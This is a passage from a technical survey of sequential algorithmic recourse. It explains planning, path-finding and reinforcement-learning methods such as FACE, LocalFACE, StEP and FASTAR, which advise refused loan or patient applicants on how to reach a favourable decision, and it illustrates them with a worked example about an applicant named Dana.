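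Ramakrishnan and colleagues compared three ways of choosing which sequence to extend. Trying short sequences first worked well when the best plan had one or two actions. For longer plans, it was better to extend the sequence with the lowest total so far, or to add an action that changes a feature the network is especially sensitive to. The sensitivity rule ignores the direction of the change. This would help in Dana's case, because Study and Save both affect her savings and so would look equally promising.

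In tests on 100 unfavourable decisions from each of three datasets, with plans of up to four actions, the method found a plan for all 100 decisions in the German credit data, 90 in the census data and 62 in the mortgage data. The mortgage network was much deeper than the others, which may have made the inner search harder.

Because the method comes from adversarial attacks, it can also find plans that work only by exploiting the network's mistakes. Ramakrishnan and colleagues gave it 16 sketches of cats that a network did not recognise as cats, and allowed one type of action, adding a straight line. It succeeded with 11. One solution added what looks like a whisker, but solutions with four and six lines look arbitrary. It is easy to see that those lines don't make a drawing more like a cat, but the same fault would be harder to spot in a loan plan.

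### A whole plan in one vector

In *Consequence-aware Sequential Counterfactual Generation*, Naumann and Ntoutsi search for the actions, their order and their amounts at once. They use a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate solutions and repeatedly combines good ones to produce new ones. Each candidate is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1, with two numbers for every action in the catalogue. The first half of the vector determines which actions the plan contains and their order, and the second half determines the amounts.

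Suppose Dana's actions are in the order Study, Change job, Save, and a candidate is

(0.1, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.9, 0.5).

Decoding it takes three steps:

1. Drop every action whose number in the first half is above 0.5. Here all three stay.
2. Sort the rest from the lowest number to the highest. This gives Study, Change job, Save.
3. Convert the numbers in the second half into amounts. If Dana can save for between 0 and 12 months, 0.5 means six months. Study and Change job have no adjustable amount, so their numbers have no effect.

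Raising the first number from 0.1 to 0.45 would move Study to the end, an order Dana cannot carry out. Raising it to 0.6 would remove Study. Small changes to the vector therefore produce different plans, and the algorithm can mix two vectors without using any information about loans. However, the encoding allows each action only once, so five rounds of Save would have to be represented as a single Save with a larger amount.

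The population has 500 vectors. In each round, the algorithm sets aside the best valid plans, meaning those that no other plan matches on every criterion and beats on at least one. The criteria are the total cost, which can be reduced when earlier steps help later ones, the distance between the first and last records, and the number of times each feature changes. The algorithm creates each new vector by pairing one of these best vectors with an ordinary one and taking each number from the better parent with 70 per cent probability. It also adds some random vectors so that the search doesn't narrow too early. After 150 rounds, it returns all the best plans, typically four for German credit and seven for census data.

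Naumann and Ntoutsi compared this genetic algorithm with the method of Ramakrishnan and colleagues, using the same actions, costs and neural networks. The genetic algorithm usually found lower-cost plans on census data, but did only slightly better on German credit data. When the older method did worse, it had often evaluated the same actions, but with amounts that broke a constraint or made the cost too high.

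The genetic algorithm was also faster, searching for plans of every length in the time the older method needed for plans of one or two actions. Naumann and Ntoutsi therefore limited the older method to two actions and compared only plans of that length, so the results are little help in judging which method is better at finding long plans. They ran everything on a free online service, whereas Ramakrishnan and colleagues had tried many sequences in parallel. On the German credit dataset, they also left out 15 of the 100 people because the older method found no valid plan for them, which makes the comparison look closer than it was.

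### How hard the problem is

None of these three methods guarantees the best plan. Lyu and colleagues cite a proof that finding it is NP-hard for random forests, even if each action changes only one feature. This means that no algorithm can solve every case in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, unless P = NP, which is still an open question. Finding the shortest route on a map is easy by comparison, but a short description of a forest can produce a map with billions of cells.

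The difficulty of the retrospective problem also depends on its states. The method of Tsirtsis and colleagues runs in polynomial time because it works through a limited list of discrete states. In *Finding Counterfactually Optimal Action Sequences in Continuous State Spaces*, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2023) prove that the problem becomes NP-hard when the states are continuous. They also present a search that always returns the best answer if it finishes, provided that similar states lead to similar results after the same action. The search ran quickly on intensive care data, even though the problem is hard in the worst case.

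Planning with numbers can be harder still. Ramakrishnan and colleagues point out that even some very limited versions are undecidable, which means no algorithm can always determine whether a plan exists. If a number can keep growing, the search may never run out of new states, and there is no general rule for when it can stop without missing a plan.

Limiting the length of the plan avoids this difficulty. The German credit catalogue has seven actions, so there are at most 7 + 49 + 343 + 2,401 = 2,800 sequences of up to four actions. If each takes about 15 seconds, one computer could try them all in 12 hours. Allowing a fifth action would add as many as 16,807 sequences, which would take almost three more days. The inner search must still find suitable amounts for the actions in each sequence, and it can miss them.

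The limit probably excludes few useful plans, since most people would struggle to follow a plan with ten steps. The lowest-cost plans that Naumann and Ntoutsi found rarely had more than three actions. But the limit has to suit the catalogue. Dana needs three actions, so a limit of two would leave her with no plan.

### When no plan exists

Ramakrishnan and colleagues' program found no plan for 38 of the 100 mortgage cases, and its output does not show why. The researchers suggest that the catalogue may have lacked the necessary actions, the plan may have needed more than four steps, or the inner search may have settled on poor amounts. In the first case the borrower has no plan within that catalogue, but in the other two a plan exists and the program missed it.

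To prove that no plan exists, a method has to rule out every possibility. The table of Dana's states does this for plans of up to 12 months. In *Prediction without Preclusion*, Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues do it for changes to features by listing a person's whole reachable set. Their program uses a solver to find the smallest permitted change not yet on the list, adds it, and repeats until the solver proves that none are left. To save time, it handles groups of features separately if no constraint connects them, then combines the results.

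One example uses two yes-or-no features, whether someone has applied before and whether they are at least 60. Both can change from "no" to "yes" but not back. The most accurate model refuses only people with "yes" for both, who can't change either answer to get approved. The data includes 42 such people, 15 of whom would have repaid the loan.

This kind of proof also applies to plans, as long as the constraints describe what a person can reach in total and not just in one step. Every plan ends at some record, so if the model rejects every record the constraints allow, no plan can succeed. The reverse does not hold, because the constraints may allow records that no available actions lead to.

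Kothari and colleagues measured how many refused people had no recourse on three credit datasets:

| Dataset | Logistic regression | Boosted trees | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO | 22.2% | 22.3% | 31.3% |
| German credit | 7.4% | 7.1% | 28.6% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 15.6% | 16.5% | 0.2% |

They used only constraints that apply to everyone, such as that nobody gets younger. Real applicants face further limits, like Dana's pay freeze, so the true shares of people without recourse are probably higher. On the FICO data, the boosted trees and the random forest were about equally accurate, but the boosted trees left fewer people without recourse, so a lender could choose them with almost no loss of accuracy.

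Ordinary generators don't reliably identify people who have no recourse. With boosted trees as the decision model on the FICO data, DiCE found no counterfactual for 42.7 per cent of refused applicants, though about half of those applicants did have recourse. For another 42.1 per cent, it returned a record that broke the constraints. When Kothari and colleagues gave the method of Ustun and colleagues only simple constraints, about 99 per cent of the people refused by the logistic regression seemed to have recourse.

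A complete list is possible only if the features take a limited number of values. Cheon, Stewart and colleagues (2025), in *Responsiveness Verification*, replace the list with a random sample, which also allows for continuous features and uncertain side effects. They estimate the probability that a random permitted change leads to the desired label. If no change in a sample of $n$ does so, an auditor can conclude that this probability is below $\tau$, with a risk of error of at most $\alpha$, provided that

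$$n > \frac{\log \alpha}{\log (1 - \tau)}$$

For $\tau$ = 1 per cent and $\alpha$ = 5 per cent, this takes 299 samples.

But a probability below 1 per cent may still be above zero, and an applicant needs only one plan that works. Dana's catalogue allows 27 three-action sequences if she can repeat actions, and only one gets her the loan. With a larger catalogue and a longer plan, the successful sequences could easily be too rare to appear in a sample.

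Cheon and colleagues also remove constraints one at a time to see which ones keep a prediction from changing. The same test is useful for a plan. If the better job didn't require a certificate, Dana could change jobs and save for six months, and the lender would approve her after 7 months instead of 13.

### Whole groups without recourse

Checking people one by one can miss those who are not in the data. Lawless, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions*, instead look for confined regions, which are ranges of feature values within which nobody has recourse. Their method works for linear models and uses Farkas' lemma, by which a set of linear inequalities has no solution exactly when some weighted sum of them gives a contradiction. For example, suppose Dana's income stays at 40 and she can never save more than 9, but recourse would require savings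 of at least 10. The inequalities savings ≤ 9 and −savings ≤ −10 add up to 0 ≤ −1, so she has no recourse. The method searches for the largest region where such a contradiction exists for everyone.

Lawless and colleagues grouped people by characteristics they can't change, such as age and gender. On the FICO data, checking only the people in the training set suggested that everyone had recourse in 91.6 per cent of the 155 groups, but the true figure was 54.2 per cent. On the Give Me Some Credit data, nobody had recourse in 18.3 per cent of the 715 groups. Their method took less than five seconds on average.

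It also works without any personal data, so Lawless and colleagues could apply it to a published scoring system that Pennsylvania developed for criminal sentencing. The system uses 37 features to predict whether someone will reoffend, and a score under 5 counts as low risk. They kept age and gender fixed but allowed any logically possible criminal record. They found two confined regions, including one for men aged 21 to 25, who cannot score as low risk even with the best possible record. A 25-year-old man leaves this group when he turns 26, but that does not help him if the court sentences him before then.

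## Paths through states that resemble real people

Planning methods need a catalogue of actions. A lender that wants to advise refused applicants usually has no such catalogue, but it does have records of past applicants. Several researchers therefore use these records to find a path, a series of states that leads from a refused applicant's current record to an accepted one. Unlike a plan, a path does not specify the actions needed to move between states.

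Dana's quickest plan is to study, change jobs and save, which takes her along the path (40, 5, no, 24), (40, 2, yes, 30), (54, 2, yes, 0), (54, 5, yes, 6). Anyone can use the catalogue to work out the path from the plan. Without the catalogue, Dana would see that her income should rise from 40 to 54 but would have to find out for herself how to raise it.

One step of a path can also change many features at once, because it usually leads from one person's record to another's. De Toni and colleagues faced this problem when they compared PEAR with FACE, a path method. They regarded FACE as producing example records "and not sequences", so they took its final record and applied the changes one at a time in random order.

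A path gives more guidance than an endpoint because it sets intermediate targets. If each target resembles a real person's record, the path avoids combinations of features that nobody has.

### A shortest path through other people's records

Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019), in *FACE*, object that an ordinary counterfactual may tell low-skilled mortgage applicants to double their salary, which may be hard unless they gain skills first. They want a series of small changes that stays where records are plentiful. Their algorithm has four steps:

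1. Treat every training record as a point, and connect two points if the distance between them is at most ε.
2. Remove connections that would require an impossible change, such as getting younger. The user supplies these rules in a "conditions function".
3. Give each remaining connection a weight.
4. Mark the accepted records that have both a high enough predicted probability and enough similar records around them. Then find the path with the lowest total weight from the applicant to one of these, using Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for shortest routes.

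In the main version, the weight of the connection between records $x_i$ and $x_j$ is

$$w_{ij} = -\log \hat p\!\left(\frac{x_i + x_j}{2}\right) \cdot \|x_i - x_j\|$$

where $\hat p$ is an estimate, between 0 and 1, of how common records are at the midpoint. The logarithm makes a connection through a sparse region count as longer than an equally long one through a dense region.

Suppose the lender's files include seven past applicants who, like Dana, have no certificate. Two have savings of 5, with incomes of 45 and 50. Five have an income of 40, with savings of 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. We measure distance the same way as for Dana's nearest counterfactual, and ε is 0.4.

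| Route | Total distance | Density at each midpoint | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income 45, then 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.69 = 0.35 |
| Savings 6, 7, 8, 9, then 10 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 × 1.61 = 1.61 |

FACE returns the income route. If fewer applicants lay along that route and its density were 0.02, its weight would be 0.5 × 3.91 = 1.96, and FACE would return the savings route instead, even though nothing about Dana had changed.

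With these settings, FACE could not return her quickest plan, even if the files contained someone in each of the plan's states, because Study and Change job both exceed the distance limit of 0.4. Study changes her savings by 3, a distance of 0.6, and Change job changes her income by 14, a distance of 0.7. Yet changing jobs takes her one month, while a round of saving takes six months and covers a distance of only 0.2.

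Poyiadzi and colleagues tested FACE on an artificial dataset and on images of handwritten digits. On the artificial data, FACE found no path when the settings were too strict and a bad path when they were too loose, so the user has to choose settings in between. On the digits, it found smooth paths from a zero to an eight through other zeros. Each image on these paths is a real handwritten digit, but the paths don't record changes that actually happened. The paper leaves comparing them with real changes to future work.

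### Searching close to the applicant

FACE cannot find a path for an applicant if no other record lies within ε of theirs. Small, Clark and colleagues (2023) make this criticism in *Counterfactual Explanations via Locally-guided Sequential Algorithmic Recourse* and also object that FACE needs access to data from every region. Their alternative, LocalFACE, works in three stages.

The first stage looks for a target. From the current position $x_t$, the program examines the nearest records and selects the one with the highest value of

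$$\frac{f(x_i)}{1 + \|x_i - x_t\|}$$

where $f$ is here the predicted probability of the desired label. It moves part of the way towards that record, adjusts for the direction of its recent moves, and repeats this until the probability is high enough. The second stage builds a small graph between the applicant and the target, from records that lie in roughly the right direction. In the strict version, two records can be any distance apart as long as the density stays above a minimum all along the line between them. The third stage finds the shortest path through this graph.

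Small and colleagues applied LocalFACE to a model that predicts whether intensive-care patients are ready for discharge. LocalFACE found a path for all 2,806 patients in the test set, taking 0.453 seconds on average and reading 0.28 per cent of the training data at each step. They did not run FACE or any other method for comparison.

One patient's path included a lower temperature, a lower blood bicarbonate level and an end to mechanical ventilation. These changes make clinical sense, but doctors would still have to choose a treatment to lower the temperature. Another path included a shorter stay in intensive care, which is impossible once the days have passed. Small and colleagues acknowledge this, but suggest that the path could prompt a doctor to ask whether the same readings would have justified an earlier discharge.

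Hamer, Perello and colleagues (2023), in *Simple Steps to Success*, do without a complete path. Their method, StEP, gives the applicant a direction, waits for the applicant to move, and calculates a new direction from the new record. It first divides the training records into clusters. For a person at $x$, the direction towards cluster $c$ is

$$\vec d_c = \sum_{x' \in c,\; f(x') = 1} \alpha(\|x' - x\|)\,(x' - x)$$

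The sum includes only accepted records, and $\alpha$ normally gives nearby ones more weight. With $\alpha(z) = 1/z^2$, an accepted record at distance 1 adds a vector of length 1, and one at distance 2 adds a vector of length 1/2. Without clusters, two groups of accepted applicants on either side could produce a direction into the empty space between them.

Hamer and colleagues prove that only formulas of this form satisfy six conditions, including that refused records have no influence and that small changes in the data cause only small changes in the direction. None of the conditions requires that a person be able to move in the given direction, so the proof doesn't show that the advice is feasible. StEP relies on separate constraints for feasibility, such as one that stops it from recommending less education.

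They compared StEP with FACE, DiCE and C-CHVAE, a method that looks for accepted records close to the applicant's own in a compressed version of the data. Each method produced three recommendations per person. These are the results with logistic regression as the decision model:

| Method | Credit card default: success, distance | Give Me Some Credit: success, distance | Census income: success, distance |
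|---|---|---|---|
| StEP | 100%, 7.06 | 98%, 15.32 | 100%, 2.39 |
| DiCE | 100%, 35.28 | 99%, 103.68 | 100%, 6.75 |
| FACE | 54%, 4.46 | 98%, 2.97 | 63%, 3.02 |
| C-CHVAE | 100%, 7.88 | 6%, 2.24 | 100%, 2.57 |

Success here means at least one of the three recommendations worked. On the census data, only 54 per cent of StEP's individual paths worked. The distances cover only successful recommendations, so FACE's low distance on the credit-card data leaves out nearly half the people.

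FACE's paths were also very short, averaging between 1.0 and 2.2 steps across datasets and models. On Give Me Some Credit, nearly all of them went straight from the applicant to an accepted record, so they were no more informative than the endpoint alone. Hamer and colleagues had set ε to 3. When they lowered it to 1, StEP's step size, FACE found very few paths, and none on some tasks.

### Paths that keep other options open

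Two paths of similar length can differ in how easily someone could later switch to another path. *Navigating Explanatory Multiverse Through Counterfactual Path Geometry* (Sokol, Small and Xuan, 2023) gives the example of a refused applicant who could take a full-time job or go into higher education, where choosing one may rule out the other. It calls the set of paths open to a person the "explanatory multiverse" and compares paths by three properties. Agency is the number of different outcomes still available at each step. Loss of opportunity is the share of outcomes that a step puts out of reach unless the person backtracks. Choice complexity depends on how early the paths separate, so a path that shares its first steps with many others does better.

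To combine these, they define the opportunity potential of target $a$ with respect to target $b$. It measures how far someone can go towards $a$ while still getting closer to $b$. If $z_a$ and $z_b$ are the straight lines from the person's record to the two targets, it equals

$$l_{a,b} = \frac{z_a \cdot z_b}{z_a \cdot z_a}$$

with values below 0 counted as 0 and values above 1 counted as 1.

Dana's possible targets include an income of 50, savings of 10, or a mixture with an income of 45 and savings of 7.5. In units of typical variation, these are changes of (0.5, 0), (0, 1) and (0.25, 0.5). The first two have an opportunity potential of 0 with respect to each other, since a higher income brings her no closer to the savings target. The mixture's potential is 0.125 / 0.3125 = 0.4 with respect to the income target and 1 with respect to the savings target. If Dana can move in that direction,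 the mixture therefore keeps more options open.

We can use her catalogue to measure lost options in months. At the start, she is 13 months from approval by her quickest plan and 30 months away by saving alone. After Study, she is 7 months away by the quickest plan but 48 by saving alone, because she has to replace the money she spent. If she does one round of Save instead, she is still 13 months away by the quickest plan, but 24 by saving alone.

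Sokol and colleagues built FACELIFT, a version of FACE that takes the five or ten nearest counterfactuals and returns the one with the highest opportunity potential. With five candidates, its average opportunity potential on three tabular datasets was between 0.61 and 0.82, against 0.21 to 0.31 for FACE, but its targets were 3 to 16 per cent further away. Some advantage was certain, because FACELIFT selects for the quantity the test measures. The comparison also favours FACELIFT because the other methods' alternative targets had to be at least one unit apart. FACELIFT's alternatives were its own lower-ranked candidates, which could be close together and so easier to approach at the same time.

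An applicant can also start with several targets to keep options open. *Feasible Recourse Plan via Diverse Interpolation* (Nguyen, Bui and Nguyen, 2023) uses "plan" to mean an unordered set of alternative recommendations. The method picks a few accepted records that are near the applicant but lie in different directions. It then moves from the applicant towards each one and stops at the first point that the decision model accepts.

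The move to the target can follow a graph like FACE's or a straight line. A straight line can pass through states that lack a feature the target depends on. Suppose one of the chosen records is (55, 10, yes, 24), with a score of 75. Dana's score reaches 60 when she is 40 per cent of the way there, at an income of 46 and savings of 7. The certificate is then 40 per cent "yes" and 60 per cent "no", and the method rounds it to "no", the more probable value. The recommendation is therefore (46, 7, no, 24), which gives Dana a higher income without the certificate she needs to earn it.

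In tests on four datasets, the straight-line version gave recommendations closer to the applicant's record than DiCE did. Paths through the graph were more varied than FACE's but longer. On German credit data, for example, their average length was 0.55 with one version of the method, compared with 0.24 for FACE.

### From many people to one person

These methods all depend on the inference that one person can move from each point on the path to the next because neighbouring points are close together and there are real people at or near every point. Valero-Leal, Larrañaga and Bielza (2025), in *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning*, call this a hypothesis. Their method keeps it but replaces the individual records with a learned estimate of density, which protects the privacy of the people in the data. They report more actionable counterfactuals than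 earlier methods on 15 synthetic datasets. But they measure actionability by the length of the path, counting sparse regions as longer, so the result assumes the hypothesis is true.

A path through closely spaced, densely populated states does not by itself show that a person could follow it. A survey of adults would include people of every height between 160 and 180 centimetres, with small gaps and high density throughout, but no adult could grow taller by following that path. A dataset collected at one time shows where different people are, but not whether anyone moved between those places or in which direction. Some people with an income of 45 may have earned 50 before their hours were cut.

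Poyiadzi and colleagues address features like height by letting users list them in the conditions function, which removes the corresponding connections. They call knowing what to list essential, but in practice the lists are often incomplete. For the census data, Nguyen and colleagues held only marital status and gender fixed, although the data also record race and native country. Small and colleagues allowed age to vary by about 25 years in either direction. Sokol and colleagues set no limits on feature changes in their tabular tests. Better lists would correct all three problems.

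They would not help with differences that are missing from the data. The past applicant with an income of 45 may work for an employer that has not frozen pay, or may have got the job through a relative. The lender's file looks the same either way. Dana cannot follow the income route that FACE returns because her employer has frozen pay. As with endpoints, excluding that route would require a rule about the freeze.

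Density can also reflect who had access to credit in the past. In the tests by Hamer and colleagues, only 8 per cent of the accepted training records in Give Me Some Credit belonged to people aged 59 or under. C-CHVAE holds age fixed and imitates accepted records for that age, and they attribute its 6 per cent success rate to having few examples to imitate. The other methods found recourse for nearly everyone on the same data, so a shortage of examples can make recourse look impossible when it exists. In a density-weighted graph, a group that lenders used to turn away would likewise face longer paths, or none, even if the present model would accept its members on the same terms as everyone else.

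States that people pass through quickly are also likely to be missing from a lender's data. Right after changing jobs, Dana would have savings of 2 and no time in her new job. Few people apply for a loan in that position, so the lender would have few records like it, and a density-based method would treat a normal stage of her plan as a barrier.

Despite these objections, there are two good reasons to choose an endpoint in a dense region of the data. First, if many people have a certain combination of features, the combination is possible for someone, so advice to aim for it is less likely to be absurd. Second, predictions tend to be more reliable where there are more data. Poyiadzi and colleagues point out that an applicant whom the model accepts in a region of high uncertainty may get the loan and then default. These reasons give much less support to choosing a path through dense regions.

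### Records of the same people over time

Data that follow the same people over time would show which moves they make. The intensive-care data came close, because they included readings from earlier in some patients' stays, but LocalFACE treats each reading as a separate record. Small and colleagues plan to add the paths that patients took and compare them with the recommended ones. Sokol and colleagues also intend to work with sequences of observations, such as health records. The method of Tsirtsis and colleagues starts from what one person did over time, but it reviews past decisions and does not advise on new ones.

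A lender with yearly records of its customers could keep FACE's graph and change only the weights. Let $P_{ij}$ be the share of people in state $i$ who are in state $j$ a year later. With the weight $-\log P_{ij}$, the total for a path is

$$-\sum \log P_{ij} = -\log \prod P_{ij}$$

so the shortest path is the most probable one. Suppose that, among customers with records like Dana's, 2 per cent have an income of 45 a year later, and half of those reach 50 the year after. The probability of the income route is 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01. If 30 per cent add 2 to their savings in a year, and the same share do so in each later year, the three years it takes to get from 5 to at least 10 have a probability of 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027. The savings route is now the shorter one, whereas FACE preferred the income route by a wide margin.

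This would still describe what happened to other people. The 2 per cent may have had advantages that Dana lacks, and many of the rest may never have tried to raise their income. But it would guarantee that somebody had made each move on the path.

### Stopping halfway

People can abandon a path at any point, which is a reason to want each state on it to be at least as good as the one before. Dana's quickest plan breaks this rule twice, because Study lowers her score and Change job resets her months in the job. Following the rule would leave her with the plan the greedy search found, which is to save for 30 months.

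However, the lender's decision is a poor measure of how well off she is. Changing jobs raises her income from 40 to 54, and few people would call that a setback just because a lender would refuse them for another six months. The loss after Study is more real, because she has 3,000 less and a certificate that is worth nothing to the lender and perhaps little to her unless someone hires her.

In medicine, a bad intermediate state can do harm even if the patient completes the path. One of LocalFACE's recommended paths briefly puts a patient back on a breathing tube, and the patient's predicted readiness for discharge drops at that step. Small and colleagues note that reintubation is not uncommon after patients come off ventilation. But it is a complication doctors try to avoid, so the case for a rule against getting worse is much stronger here than for Dana's savings.

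One could instead measure each state by the time left until approval. For Dana this falls from 13 months to 7, then 6, then 0, so her plan would pass. The quickest plan always passes this test, since every completed action leaves less to do, and so the test says nothing about the danger of stopping. A more useful figure is how long approval would take if a later step turned out to be impossible. For Dana, the doubtful step is the new job:

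| Plan | Months if she gets the job | Lowest score on the way | Months if nobody hires her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study, Change job, Save | 13 | 44 | 54 |
| Save, Study, Change job, Save | 19 | 46 | 54 |
| Save five times | 30 | 50 | 30 |

Saving before she studies keeps her score slightly higher, but it delays approval by six months and doesn't protect her if she can't get the job. In that case, whichever she did first, she would have spent six months on the course and would need another 18 months to replace the 3,000. Compared with saving alone, the quickest plan gets her the loan 17 months sooner if she gets the job and 24 months later if she doesn't.

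## Plans when actions can fail

So far, Dana has either got the new job at the first attempt or never got it. More realistically, she might fail and apply again. Suppose that once she has the certificate, each attempt to change job takes a month and succeeds half the time. If an attempt fails, she has spent another month in her old job and nothing else has changed.

Her quickest plan, "Study, Change job, Save", now works with probability 0.5. If nobody hires her in the seventh month, she still moves on to Save and finishes at (40, 3, yes, 37) with a score of 46. A plan with $k$ attempts to change job takes $12 + k$ months and works with probability $1 - 0.5^k$, so five attempts would give her a 97 per cent chance in 17 months. But she would have to keep looking for new jobs for all five months, even if the first employer hired her.

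The rule "study, apply until someone hires you, then save for six months" avoids both problems. The chance that Dana is still looking halves with each month of applying, so she is certain to succeed eventually. The search takes two months on average, so the average total is 6 + 2 + 6 = 14 months. No fixed list of actions is equivalent to this rule, because what she does in the eighth month depends on whether she was hired in the seventh.

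### From a plan to a policy

The usual mathematical description of such a problem is a Markov decision process, which has four parts:

- a set of states, such as Dana's possible records
- a set of actions, such as Study, Change job and Save
- transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$
- a cost $c(s, a)$ for each action, here its duration in months, or a reward to maximise instead

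"Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and the action, and not on how the person got there. A policy is a function $\pi: S \to A$ that gives an action for every state. Dana's rule is a policy:

| State | Action | Average months to approval |
|---|---|---|
| (40, 5, no, 24) | Study | 14 |
| (40, 2, yes, 30 or more) | Change job | 8 |
| (54, 2, yes, 0) | Save | 6 |
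| (54, 5, yes, 6) | none needed | 0 |

Under the best policy, the average cost $V(s)$ still to come from state $s$ satisfies

$$V(s) = \min_a \Big[ c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V(s') \Big]$$

After Study, each attempt to change job takes one month. It has a 50% chance of succeeding, which leaves six months to go; otherwise Dana's position is unchanged. The expected number of months remaining is therefore $V = 1 + 0.5 \times 6 + 0.5 \times V$, which gives $V = 8$.

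If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the whole policy takes $12 + 1/p$ months on average. Saving alone takes 30 months, so the course is quicker on average if $p$ is above 1/18, or about 6 per cent.

Dana may not know $p$. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that employers value her certificate. If they do, each attempt has a 50% chance of success, and if they don't, every attempt fails. After $n$ failures, the probability that they value it is $1/(1 + 2^n)$, and the next attempt has half that probability of succeeding. An attempt takes a month, and a new job would cut the time left from 48 months to 6. Another attempt is worthwhile if its probability of success, multiplied by the 42 months saved, is more than one month. This is true after four failures, when the probability that employers value the certificate is 1/17, but not after five, when it is 1/33. Dana should apply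 up to five times and go back to saving if every attempt fails.

Dana's record shows how many attempts have failed, because each one adds a month to the 30 she has in her job after the course. A policy could therefore tell her to stop at 35 months. Other applicants start with different amounts of time in their jobs, so that number alone would not show how many of their attempts had failed, and the state would need a separate count. *SafeAR* (Wu, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out that the state may need to include features that the decision model doesn't use. In its example, an insurer's model uses resting heart rate, but exercise first changes the calories a person burns. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025), which deals with people who apply repeatedly, adds their past applications and latest recommendations to the state.

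### FASTAR

Verma, Dickerson and Hines asked for sequences of actions in Research Challenge 2 and soon proposed a method themselves. *Amortized Generation of Sequential Algorithmic Recourses for Black-box Models* (Verma, Hines and Dickerson, 2021) presents FASTAR, which turns a recourse problem into a Markov decision process and learns a policy for it. The paper's opening example is a 25-year-old cleaner who earns 20,000 and left education after high school. The cleaner might spend three or four years on a degree, with or without a part-time job, and then become a clerk earning 60,000 or a technician earning 80,000.

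In FASTAR, a state is a complete record. In the tests, an action changes one feature the person can act on, and linked features may then change too. In one example, moving up a level of education has a 50 per cent chance of also moving the person into the next age group. An action that would break a constraint leaves the record unchanged. FASTAR can use simple rules such as "age cannot fall" and "more education raises age", so the designer doesn't need a full causal model.

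The reward has three parts. In simplified notation, taking action $a$ in state $s$ and arriving at $s'$ earns

$$R = -\,d(s, a) \;-\; \lambda\, m(s') \;+\; r(s')$$

Here $d$ is the cost of the action, $m$ is the distance from the new record to the nearest one in the training data, and $\lambda$ is the weight on that distance. The reward $r$ is 100 if the decision model gives the new record the desired label, and otherwise it is the probability the model assigns to that label. Without this small reward, the program would have no measure of progress until it happened to reach an accepted record.

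FASTAR improves its policy through trial and error, using a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation. One neural network takes a record and gives each action a probability, and a second estimates how much reward to expect from that record. The program starts from records in the training data, tries actions, and compares the rewards with the estimates. Actions that did better than expected become more probable, and the others less so. Each adjustment is small, so a few lucky runs cannot distort the whole policy.

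Training took about two hours for one dataset and one hour each for the other two. The trained network can then recommend actions for any applicant without a new search. Verma and colleagues also tried policy iteration, an exact method that works through every state. With four possible values for each numerical feature, the German credit data have about 142 billion states. Policy iteration took 24 hours with nine of the 20 features and ran out of time with eleven.

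They give several reasons for not using classical planning. One is that most planning algorithms need to know the goal state in advance. This reason is weak, because the search for Dana's quickest plan needed only a test of whether the lender would approve. Their better reason is that most planners have to start again for each applicant.

Verma and colleagues compared FASTAR with several versions of DiCE, other generators, and a greedy method that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The table shows some of their results.

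| Dataset | Method | Desired label reached | Constraints kept | Features changed | Seconds per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | FASTAR | 97.3% | 100% | 1.22 | 0.07 |
| | Greedy | 49.8% | 100% | 1.81 | 4.59 |
| | DiCE, random search | 100% | 93.4% | 1.93 | 0.17 |
| Census income | FASTAR | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.015 |
| | Greedy | 97.7% | 95.0% | 1.18 | 0.27 |
| | DiCE, random search | 100% | 90.0% | 1.64 | 0.22 |
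| Credit default | FASTAR | 99.9% | 100% | 1.008 | 0.051 |
| | Greedy | 65.1% | 99.9% | 1.25 | 4.67 |
| | DiCE, random search | 100% | 97.7% | 2.33 | 0.39 |

FASTAR scores perfectly on constraints because its transitions do not allow a violation. The times exclude training. On German credit, FASTAR is a tenth of a second faster per person than DiCE's random search, so it would have to generate recourse for about 72,000 people before the time saved offset two hours of training. Compared with MACE, which took at least 38 seconds per person, it would need fewer than 200 people.

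### How much planning the tests required

The column for features changed counts the differences between each person's first and last records. On average, FASTAR changed slightly more than one feature. On the census data it changed exactly one, which was always numeric rather than a category such as education or occupation. None of the 7,229 people in that test therefore gained a degree or a new job, as the cleaner did.

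Most people in the census data could also reach the desired label easily. The greedy method succeeded for 97.7 per cent of people, and a program that took up to 50 random actions succeeded for 80.9 per cent. The other two datasets were harder, with random actions succeeding for only 23.7 and 12.8 per cent. FASTAR did far better than the greedy method on these two, so its trained policy learned something that looking one step ahead misses. It may have learned to keep changing one feature through several steps that bring little immediate reward, which requires looking ahead but not working out the order of different actions.

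The constraint scores have a similar weakness. The greedy method had no information about causal constraints but still satisfied them in at least 95 per cent of cases. A recommendation that changes only one feature has few chances to violate a causal constraint between two features.

Verma and colleagues also don't describe any actions failing in these tests. Their results show that a policy can quickly produce recommendations for many people, but not how well it responds when a step goes wrong, and a policy is useful to Dana mainly in those cases.

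### What the reward encourages

A policy that always changes the same feature may result from how the designer wrote the reward. Panagiotou and Ntoutsi (2023) investigate this in *Learning impartial policies for sequential counterfactual explanations using Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that FASTAR changes a single feature just once for every applicant. That is a fair reading of the census results but too strong for German credit, where the average was 1.22 features.

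Their own experiments use a different kind of network, which picks a feature and then a new value for it, and may change each feature only once. They compared two rewards. The first depends only on the final label, with 5 points for reaching the desired one and a penalty of 10 for breaking a rule. The second adds feedback at every step before that:

$$R = 10\,\big(P(s') - P(s_0)\big) - \delta(s', s_0)$$

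where $P$ is the probability of the desired label, $s_0$ is the applicant's original record and $\delta$ is the distance from it. Panagiotou and Ntoutsi measured the variety of each policy's actions with an entropy score. The score is 0 if everyone gets the same one-step recommendation, and rises as the policy spreads its changes over more features and steps.

On census data, the second reward raised the entropy score from 0.29 to 0.82, but it also raised the average number of changed features from 1.18 to 5.35. That average rose from 1.77 to 8.16 on a credit approval dataset and by less on German credit, from 1.46 to 1.71.

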